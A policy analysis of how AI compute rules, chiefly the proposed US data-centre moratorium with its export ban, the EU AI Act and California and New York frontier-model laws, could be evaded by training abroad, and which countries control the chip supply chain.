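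Six people told Reuters that the Emirates are revising the plan. According to four of them, the single 26-square-kilometre campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering adding air defences and putting some buildings underground. Dispersed sites should survive an attack better and could handle inference well. They would be less suited to training one very large model, and American inspectors would have more buildings to check.

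## Would an American moratorium slow AI or move it abroad?

An American moratorium on new AI data centres would slow the growth of the world's computing capacity, at least for a year or two. After that, the effect would depend on whether chips meant for American sites could go abroad instead. The main bill in Congress would block most of those shipments by banning exports of AI hardware to almost every country. State limits on data centres do little to slow AI, though they can protect people who live near the sites.

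### What the moratorium bill covers

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026, and a House version, H.R. 9442, followed in June. PolicySoup's *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed the Senate bill as in committee in August. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by January 3, 2027.

Under the U.S. Senate bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a site counts as an AI data centre if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its components with liquid.

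Twenty megawatts can power about 10,000 Blackwell chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each, and a rack of 72 draws about six times the 20-kilowatt limit. The bill would therefore cover any large modern AI site and some weather-forecasting supercomputers. A developer could not avoid it by splitting a project into adjacent 19-megawatt buildings, because the bill adds together connected sites under common ownership.

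Under the bill, construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" during the moratorium, so work would stop even at half-built sites. This is stricter than the limits in Singapore and Dublin, where companies could finish projects they had already started. The bill has no exemption for universities or the military.

The ban on upgrades closes a large gap. At 16-bit precision, a Blackwell Ultra does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H200 for about 1.4 times the power. An owner who replaced H200s with Blackwell Ultras could get nearly 80% more computing from the same electricity, without a new building. But the bill does not define upgrading, and owners would argue that replacing worn-out servers with current models is maintenance.

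Existing data centres could keep running, so a developer could still train a larger model by taking chips away from other work or running them for longer. Better methods would also get more out of each chip. AI progress would therefore slow less than the growth of computing.

The bill sets no fine or prison term for companies that build anyway. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. It would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, energy, emissions, noise and wages. These would be useful to neighbours but little help in overseeing AI developers, because they would not have to include the number of chips or the models trained on them.

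### What would end it

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions, including a law that expressly ended the moratorium. These laws would have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, and require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities could reject them.

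These conditions tie together the aims of slowing AI and protecting residents. A town worried only about its electricity bills would have to wait for a national law on AI wealth before anyone could build a data centre there, even if the town wanted one. Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The conditions would still matter for the export ban, which uses them as a test for other countries.

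### How the export ban would stop relocation

American companies could probably keep building data centres in Norway or Malaysia under the bill. Its text does not expressly limit the moratorium to the United States, but American courts presume that a law applies only at home unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

To stop chips from moving abroad, section 4 would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. The ban would cover chips, servers, networking equipment and storage, regardless of performance. It would start on the day of enactment, with no exception for allies. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9442 (119th) Bill Overview* describes a similar provision in the House bill.

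Very few countries, if any, would qualify at first. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not require government approval before every release of an AI product, and it does not provide for sharing the industry's wealth. Unless the Commerce Department interpreted "comparable" very loosely, the ban would cover Britain, Japan and Germany as well as China and the Emirates.

Suppose a company has to abandon a half-built data centre in Ohio and builds one in Norway instead. It could not lawfully send its chips there from the United States. It also could not order Nvidia's latest chips from Taiwan, because the ban covers shipments between foreign countries of goods subject to US export law, and the foreign direct product rule applies that law to leading Taiwanese-made chips.

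Nvidia would then have hardly any lawful buyers for new AI chips, since American data centres could not install them and foreign ones could not import them. This would slow AI much more than the construction ban alone. It would also be extremely expensive for Taiwan and for Nvidia, which has large supply commitments.

Opponents' prediction that a moratorium would simply move the computing overseas therefore applies only to a bill without section 4, the export ban. Congress might well pass such a bill if chipmakers and allied governments lobbied against the ban.

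### What the export ban leaves open

Companies could still use chips that are already abroad. Roughly 28% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States, and the bill does not mention remote access. It bans transfers within a foreign country, but it is unclear whether a new rental of existing chips would count as a transfer. Even if rental stayed legal, it would add little to the total compute in use, because the chips one company rented would usually have been used by another.

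The more serious gap is that a country could qualify for chips without a moratorium of its own if it had the kind of laws that would end the American one. If Germany passed such laws while Congress was still debating its own, companies could build data centres there with American chips while construction in Ohio remained illegal. The ban would give other governments a strong reason to adopt strict AI laws early. This is an advantage for people who want AI to be regulated, but a loophole for those who want less computing in the world.

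Much would also depend on the administration, because the bill gives no procedure for deciding whether a country's laws are comparable. A Commerce Department that disliked the moratorium could approve the Emirates on the basis of a few new regulations.

The export ban would outlast the moratorium, because nothing in the bill ends it when American construction resumes. Other countries would still have to match the new American laws to get chips. That would give Washington lasting influence over foreign AI rules, but also give those countries a strong reason to develop chips without American technology.

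China already has that reason. The ban would end legal sales of H200s to China, but Huawei could keep increasing its output while American capacity stopped growing. A rough calculation shows how long the American lead might last. Suppose the total number of H100-equivalents sold worldwide, 20 million by the end of 2025, grew 3.3-fold in 2026 and the United States kept 72% of the total. It would have about 48 million when a moratorium began in January 2027.

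Zakaria estimates that there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive projection is that Huawei will produce 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. If Huawei met those figures and each chip equalled an H100, which is a generous assumption, China would have about 8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, a sixth of the American total. If Huawei's output then doubled every year, China would pass the frozen American total during 2030. A pause of a year or two would leave the United States with a large lead, but the bill has no time limit, and the lead could disappear if Congress failed to agree on the laws that would end the pause.

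### How much a one-year pause would slow the world

The earlier growth figures can be used to make a simple estimate of the effect of a one-year pause. Say the world starts with 100 units of AI compute and would normally have 330 a year later. The United States would have installed 72% of the 230 new units, or about 166. The leakage rate determines how many of those are installed abroad instead. The two higher rates below come from the earlier worked example.

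| Leakage during the year | World's compute after a year | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 164 | 50% | 7 months |
| 38% | 227 | 31% | Just under 4 months |
| 71% | 282 | 15% | About 7 weeks |

The delay in the last column is how much sooner the world would have reached the same capacity without the pause. This delay would shrink after the pause if factories had kept making chips and companies had stored them, because the companies could install them as soon as they had somewhere to put them.

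Even without an export ban, little AI computing would probably move abroad in the first year of a moratorium, because other countries could not find the electricity. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, and at the roughly $70,000 a chip in ByteDance's Malaysian deal, it sells about 6 million chips a year. If 72% of them go to the United States, they need about 9 gigawatts of new capacity there every year, which other countries would have to provide if the chips went to them instead.

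The large foreign projects and pipelines discussed so far add up to about 11 gigawatts: 5 in Abu Dhabi, 1.9 in Saudi Arabia, 3.1 in Johor on the lower count and 0.9 in Thailand. That is little more than a year of American growth, and most of it will take years to build. Only capacity added beyond these plans, or opened earlier than planned, would count as leakage.

Supporters of a moratorium are right that few countries can absorb gigawatts of data-centre capacity quickly, but this matters less if the pause lasts for years. At the building times in the Carnegie study, many replacement data centres could be open abroad by the fourth year of an American moratorium that did not include an export ban.

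### Investment, jobs and control

Critics of a pause also argue that Americans would lose the benefits of AI. Reason (2026) argues that AI companies earn money only by selling services worth more to customers than they cost, so the public benefits as well as the owners. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, makes a similar case against Sanders's later bill to ban superintelligence, citing faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families.

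This objection partly conflicts with the claim that all the computing would move abroad. If it all moved, Americans could still buy the services and would lose mainly the investment, the jobs and some control. If little of it moved, they would lose more of the services, but the moratorium would be slowing AI, as its sponsors intend.

The lost investment would be smaller than the headline figures. Most of the money buys computing equipment, and the leading chips come from Taiwan. For each $10 billion site, only about $2–3 billion goes on the building, the power supply and similar costs, and some of that leaves the area. Towns would still lose construction work and tax revenue.

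Loss of control over computing clusters is a stronger objection to a moratorium without an export ban, because a host government could seize a cluster that had moved abroad or cut off its power. With the export ban, few new chips would leave the country, so this risk would be small. The main foreign-policy problem would then be the anger of allies that could no longer buy chips.

Supporters reply that delay is valuable in itself. Sanders said the moratorium "will give us the time" to work out how to make AI safe, according to Reason. Whether a delay of seven months, or seven weeks, justifies a moratorium depends on what the government does in that time. A new approval system for AI products would probably take longer than that to set up, which is a reason to tie the end of the moratorium to legislation, as the bill does.

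The bill also cites statements by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both supported slowing down on the condition that other countries do the same. The export ban would force much of the world to slow down, but it would not fully meet that condition because China could keep building with its own chips.

Relocation hardly weakens residents' case for a moratorium. People near an abandoned site in Ohio avoid the noise, water demand and grid strain even if an identical data centre opens in Norway. But a national moratorium is a blunt way to protect them, because it also stops projects in places that want them.

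### Why state limits are easier to avoid

New York became the first state to pause new large data centres on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order blocking them for up to a year to protect the environment and the grid (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium, but Hochul decided to act alone (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). A governor can generally withdraw an executive order without a vote, so the pause is easier to end than a law would be. It will end by July 2027 unless the state extends it.

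Other states have gone less far. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium bill. Texas froze grid approvals, but such a freeze may not stop a developer who generates power on site.

State limits are easy to avoid because a developer turned away from New York can build in Pennsylvania, much as xAI expanded from Memphis into Mississippi. Federal officials would have the same authority over the chips in either state. New York could not prevent such a move with its own version of section 4, because the US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states and with foreign countries. Nearly all the world's capacity is also outside any one state, so the model gives a high leakage rate.

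The argument that computing will simply move is strongest at the state level, because a single state can lose investment while barely slowing AI. Hughes and Chayes (2026), in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, report the business groups' objections. But Hochul's stated reason for the pause was that New York needed time to develop rules for data centres, and the state still gets that time if a project goes to Pennsylvania.

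How well a state limit protects electricity customers depends partly on whether the state shares an electricity market with its neighbours. New York has its own grid operator, and most of Texas is on a separate grid with few links to other states, so a data centre that leaves either state takes most of its demand with it. Most of Maine shares a wholesale electricity market with the rest of New England. If Maine had enacted its moratorium and a project had moved to New Hampshire, the extra demand could still have raised prices in Maine.

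### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill in September 2026. It would regulate AI systems and the people who build them, so a company could not necessarily avoid it by moving its data centre abroad. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

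The ban would also cover systems that might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading developers' current systems. If that is correct, the ban would give American developers a much stronger reason to move abroad than the data-centre moratorium would.

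*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or try to circumvent the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Abroad, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls. Neither the summary nor Reason's account mentions American companies' work in other countries. The ban may not cover that work, because courts presume that a US law applies only within the United States.

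Even without a clause on foreign conduct, the ban could apply to many overseas projects. If engineers in California trained a banned system on chips in Malaysia, they would be developing it from the United States. A parent company that paid a Malaysian subsidiary to do the work could violate the ban on funding, as could a bank or investor in New York that financed it. The hardest cases would be a subsidiary with its own staff and money, and an American researcher who moved abroad to work for a foreign company.

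Congress could cover that researcher by stating that the ban applies to Americans everywhere. It has done so for nuclear weapons, to which the sponsors compare their proposed penalties. Federal law forbids anyone, inside or outside the United States, to take part in unauthorised development of an atomic weapon, and American courts can try US nationals who do so abroad. A similar clause would cover American staff at a foreign subsidiary but not their foreign colleagues, who could continue the work if they had the chips.

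The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republican support. A narrower ban would give most companies no reason to move, but it would affect the few developers with the most money and the most experience running computing abroad. The sponsors would therefore need to state whether it covers work those developers do in other countries.

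## Can a rule follow the model to market, wherever it was trained?

A government can regulate an AI model trained abroad if the developer wants to sell it in that government's territory. The rule applies to the developer or to the sale, so the location of the chips makes little difference. The European Union regulates general-purpose models this way, and California and New York have lighter laws for the largest developers. This approach helps with oversight, but it does not keep chips from a rival or limit how many data centres anyone builds. It also does little about models that a developer keeps for its own use or releases for free from another country.

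### How the EU AI Act applies to foreign developers

The AI Act applies to every "provider" that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers based outside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text, which defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A company therefore remains responsible when a foreign subsidiary or contractor trains the model for it.

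A model is on the EU market once it is first supplied commercially there, even for free. In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives examples such as offering the model in a chatbot, uploading it for download, or selling access through an API, which lets customers' software send it requests. None of these depends on where the servers are, so a model that runs in Abu Dhabi and answers a French customer's requests is on the EU market.

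The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty to protect infrastructure gives the EU some indirect influence over security at data centres in other countries.

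A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering the model there. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free, open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

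### How regulators learn about training abroad

The AI Office depends heavily on what developers report. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so under the guidelines they are expected to estimate the total compute before a large run starts. In the notification, the provider gives this estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

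The technical documentation must also include the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can roughly check these figures against each other. If a company reported 8 × 10^24 operations but enough electricity for ten times as many, the Office could ask why. The Act does not specifically require the company to disclose where the chips were.

A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that seems to meet the criteria, and companies that build products on a model can complain to the office about its provider. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer. A developer that falsified all its figures consistently would be harder to catch without records from the cloud company or help from the host country.

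### A model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold in France

Suppose an American company trains a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, on 50,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Abu Dhabi. If the run achieves 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the total is:

50,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 3.9 × 10^26 operations

The training run passes the European compute threshold on its third day. The company can foresee this when it reserves the chips, so if it plans to sell in Europe, it should notify the Commission months before it has a French customer. Before the launch, it appoints a representative in a city such as Dublin and completes its documentation and risk assessment.

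Once a bank in Paris can buy access to a model, the AI Office has the same powers over the company offering it as if the model had been trained in Lyon. It can request information and test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the company to reduce risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

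If the company has a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If it earns €4 billion of that in the EU, the fine equals 15% of one year's European revenue, while leaving would cost it all of that revenue every year, so it has a strong reason to comply. The threat is much weaker against a developer with few European customers and no assets in Europe. In either case, the AI Office cannot switch off the cluster in Abu Dhabi or stop the company from selling the model outside the EU.

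The AI Office also prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, with formal powers available if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office may not have enough staff to do much more than hold these discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found its planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

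### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition applies wherever the training takes place, but the state can most easily enforce the law against companies with offices or customers in California, which include most of the leading American developers.

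New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Act would therefore cover the American company in the example as soon as it offered its model to New Yorkers, even if all its chips and engineers were in Abu Dhabi.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
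|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Link to the territory | The model is on the EU market | None in the definition of a developer | The model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

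Both state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but dropped an earlier plan for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The fines are small for large developers. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

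SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates to a developer's own, so a company cannot avoid the $500 million test by booking its sales through a subsidiary. The computing test, however, applies to each model separately, so if three affiliates each trained their own model with 5 × 10^25 operations, none of the models would meet it.

Developers are less likely to avoid a rule by splitting the work on a single model. The compliance company Secure Privacy notes that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. It is less clear how California would treat fine-tuning by a foreign affiliate that claimed to be a separate developer. The European guidelines are clearer because they treat later work by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's development.

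### Whether Washington has displaced the state laws

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order in which it called for a "minimally burdensome" national approach and told the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

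New York's governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, despite the order, according to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley. No federal law had displaced either state's act by then. Congress could still replace both with a national standard, which might be stricter or weaker.

Developers could also argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating business outside its borders. MultiState suggests that New York's narrower territorial scope may help it withstand such challenges. As written, California's broad definition covers more training abroad, but it may be harder to defend if the state applies it to a company with little connection to California.

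### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that depends on sales can miss a powerful model if the developer never sells it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the Commission asks developers to notify it before training. A developer that has not decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it is not yet a provider and has nothing to report.

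The guidelines close part of the gap by counting internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Suppose a company in California uses an unreleased model to design a second model, which it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that the first model was essential to the product. The company would answer that it was only a research tool, and the guidelines don't settle the matter.

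Ansari cites a broader reading by the researcher Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers AI systems used inside companies, with only narrow exceptions. Even if Pistillo is right, Ansari thinks it is unclear how regulators would apply the duties in practice. An unreleased model can still cause harm, for instance if someone steals it or it takes damaging actions on the developer's network.

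SB 53 handles this better because it defines a developer without requiring a sale. A large developer's published framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, according to Kilpatrick (2025). Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's law can likewise cover an unreleased model if someone develops or operates it in the state. But a foreign company that trains and uses a model entirely abroad has little reason to worry about either state's law.

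### Weights released from another country

A developer can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Under the AI Act, a free download can still count as placing the model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models, except those with systemic risk, from some documentation duties.

Enforcement is the larger problem. If a Chinese company with no European business puts its model's weights online, the Commission can order a withdrawal, but people will already have copies. Fining the company would be difficult too. Regulators would have more success with European businesses that use the model, because those businesses have offices and customers they want to keep.

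Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider. It would have to document training that it did not carry out and may know little about. This might discourage companies from using such models in commercial products, but it would not affect someone who ran one privately.

Open models can also fall below the thresholds. A standard way to estimate training computation is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters active at a time and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

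6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American ones, even though the model drew worldwide attention. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk after considering its abilities and reach. It presumes wide reach when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download weights may not register with anyone.

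### Whether to regulate the model or the company

Thresholds have a more general weakness. Ansari lists four ways to get advanced capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use more computing power when the model answers requests. A developer might do any of these just to save money. The model would then fall outside the law even if regulators knew about every chip.

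Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it is better to regulate companies than models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Rules for a frontier company could cover all its models, including those it never releases, as well as its security and research practices.

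This would suit the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. A government has less control over a foreign developer's internal practices, and may have to make good conduct a condition of selling in its market. Ball's own proposal uses an incentive instead. Developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies, and in return would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A company that trained its models in the Gulf might accept that bargain if it sold them in the United States, because it would face American lawsuits wherever its chips were.

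### Products delayed in or withheld from Europe

Companies have repeatedly launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere, or withheld them. Three well-known cases involved Google, Apple and Meta.

| Product | First release elsewhere | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | Arrived in July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
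| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Arrived around April 2025 | Apple said EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models for images and text | September 2024 | Licence excluded developers based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation |

These cases are weak evidence against the AI Act, because its duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Google's delay concerned privacy law. Apple objected to the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to make some features work with competitors' products. Meta was disputing whether it could train AI on Europeans' public posts.

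These cases are better evidence that companies can treat Europe differently when they want to. Google and Apple came back within months, so Europeans only had to wait for the products. Meta's exclusion lasted longer but was incomplete, because its licence still let Europeans use products that other companies had built on the models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, that licence might not count as a clear exclusion from the EU market, so Meta could still have had a provider's duties.

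A developer can also reject part of the European system without leaving the EU market. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A provider that does not sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed.

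### Whether strict rules spread or drive companies away

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through global markets the "Brussels effect". In her account, a company applies the EU's standard everywhere if it needs its European customers and if making a separate version for them would cost more than meeting the strict standard worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung applied this idea to AI in a 2022 study and predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread.

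The argument is strongest for duties that apply to training. A developer is unlikely to pay for a second frontier training run just for Europe, so a safety test or security measure for the European release will often also protect users elsewhere. Duties that affect only the finished product are easier to confine to Europe, since a company can, for example, label AI-generated images for users in France but not in Texas.

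Critics reply that companies will delay their products or leave rather than comply. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI stayed, which fits Bradford's account, but such threats can influence a law while politicians are still writing it.

Lawmakers may also soften a rule to keep companies from leaving. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown, was to allow time for technical standards and other support. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in force.

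Rules have also spread between American states, though in a weaker form. Governor Gavin Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then amended its law to match California's more closely, and Skadden reports that some safety advocates thought the changes had weakened it considerably. Matching laws make compliance cheaper, which gives companies less reason to avoid either state, but they also make it harder for one state to set stricter requirements.

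Whether companies leave probably depends on what the rule requires. The present duties are mostly tests, documents and security measures, which cost a frontier developer little compared with a year's European sales. A rule that delayed every release by a year for official review would be much more likely to drive developers away, because a year-old model may have few buyers.

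## How many countries have to act together?

Fewer than ten governments could together block most attempts to avoid national rules by buying computing capacity abroad, but which governments are needed depends on the aim. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could keep the best AI chips, and the means of making them, from a rival country. Overseeing the most advanced developers depends mainly on the United States and China, where most of them have their headquarters, with help from the countries that host their data centres. A lasting limit on how much AI computing capacity the world builds needs the United States, China and the chip suppliers. Cooperation is difficult because the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are rivals.

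### Which countries control the supply of chips

Engineers lay out an AI chip's circuits with specialised software. A factory then prints the circuits on silicon using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. The finished processor sits beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

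| Step | Leading companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication of leading chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

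Blocking a step in the chip supply chain requires every country that can supply it to refuse. The Dutch government can block EUV machines on its own, and ASML has never shipped one to China. Nikon of Japan also makes the older kind of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light, so blocking those requires the Japanese government to act as well. Blocking high-bandwidth memory requires the South Korean and US governments to act together.

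The United States can apply its export controls to many foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule, but it has often preferred that allies run their own. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands for that reason.

Even three countries were slow to coordinate their export controls. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan followed in July 2023, and the main Dutch controls began that September. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Chinese factories had good reason to stock up, although ASML was also filling old orders that it had lacked the capacity to deliver sooner.

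Even a supplier with a near-monopoly can be fooled about who its customer is. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which had by then been barred from supplying Huawei for four years. The design matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, another Chinese company.

China's own factories are the longer-term threat to the group's control. SMIC, Huawei's chipmaker, makes up for its older machines by printing some layers in several passes, which is slow and ruins more chips. CXMT, another Chinese company, is working on high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

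The gap is widening for now. Feith (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee in June, attributed this in good part to American and allied export controls. Brookings notes that Chinese developers also have much less capital than their American competitors. The five governments can therefore probably deny China the best chips for several more years, but they cannot stop it from making and installing worse ones.

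Which countries cooperate matters most for a limit on construction. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. If both stopped building but the chip suppliers did not cooperate, new chips could go to the countries with the other 18%. If the suppliers cooperated but China did not, Huawei could keep expanding.

### A club that certifies countries

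In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a club of countries. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Each country would license and inspect its own companies.

Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both measures to be certified, so that it could not join the club and then resell chips to outsiders.

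A country that stays out could attract developers with lax rules, much as a tax haven attracts companies. It would lose its supply of chips, though, and developers there would lose their customers in member countries. The moratorium bill in the US Senate would use chips in a similar way, but the Commerce Department alone would judge other countries' laws.

Clubs of this kind have worked in other industries. The US aviation regulator lowered Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the regulator restored it in September 2023. The regulator was judging the Mexican government's oversight, so even a careful airline had a reason to want that oversight to improve.

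The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP in countries on the task force's "grey list" of those with weak controls. A small group can set rules for most of the world if it controls something the others need.

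The ban on imports would be much harder to enforce than the ban on chip exports, because a customs officer inspecting a gearbox cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep a military cluster outside the system.

China is the main test of whether a club could work. If it stayed out, it could offer its huge market and growing supply of chips to other countries that disliked the club's standards. If it joined, it would have to let foreigners assess its regulators. A club without China could still stop a developer from moving to the Gulf to escape American or European rules, because the Gulf does not make leading chips.

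### What Malaysia requires of exporters

Host countries can also act individually. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone who exports US-origin high-performance AI chips, or moves them through the country, needs a permit. The ministry relied on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, whose "catch-all" provision covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. A company that knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse such goods must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

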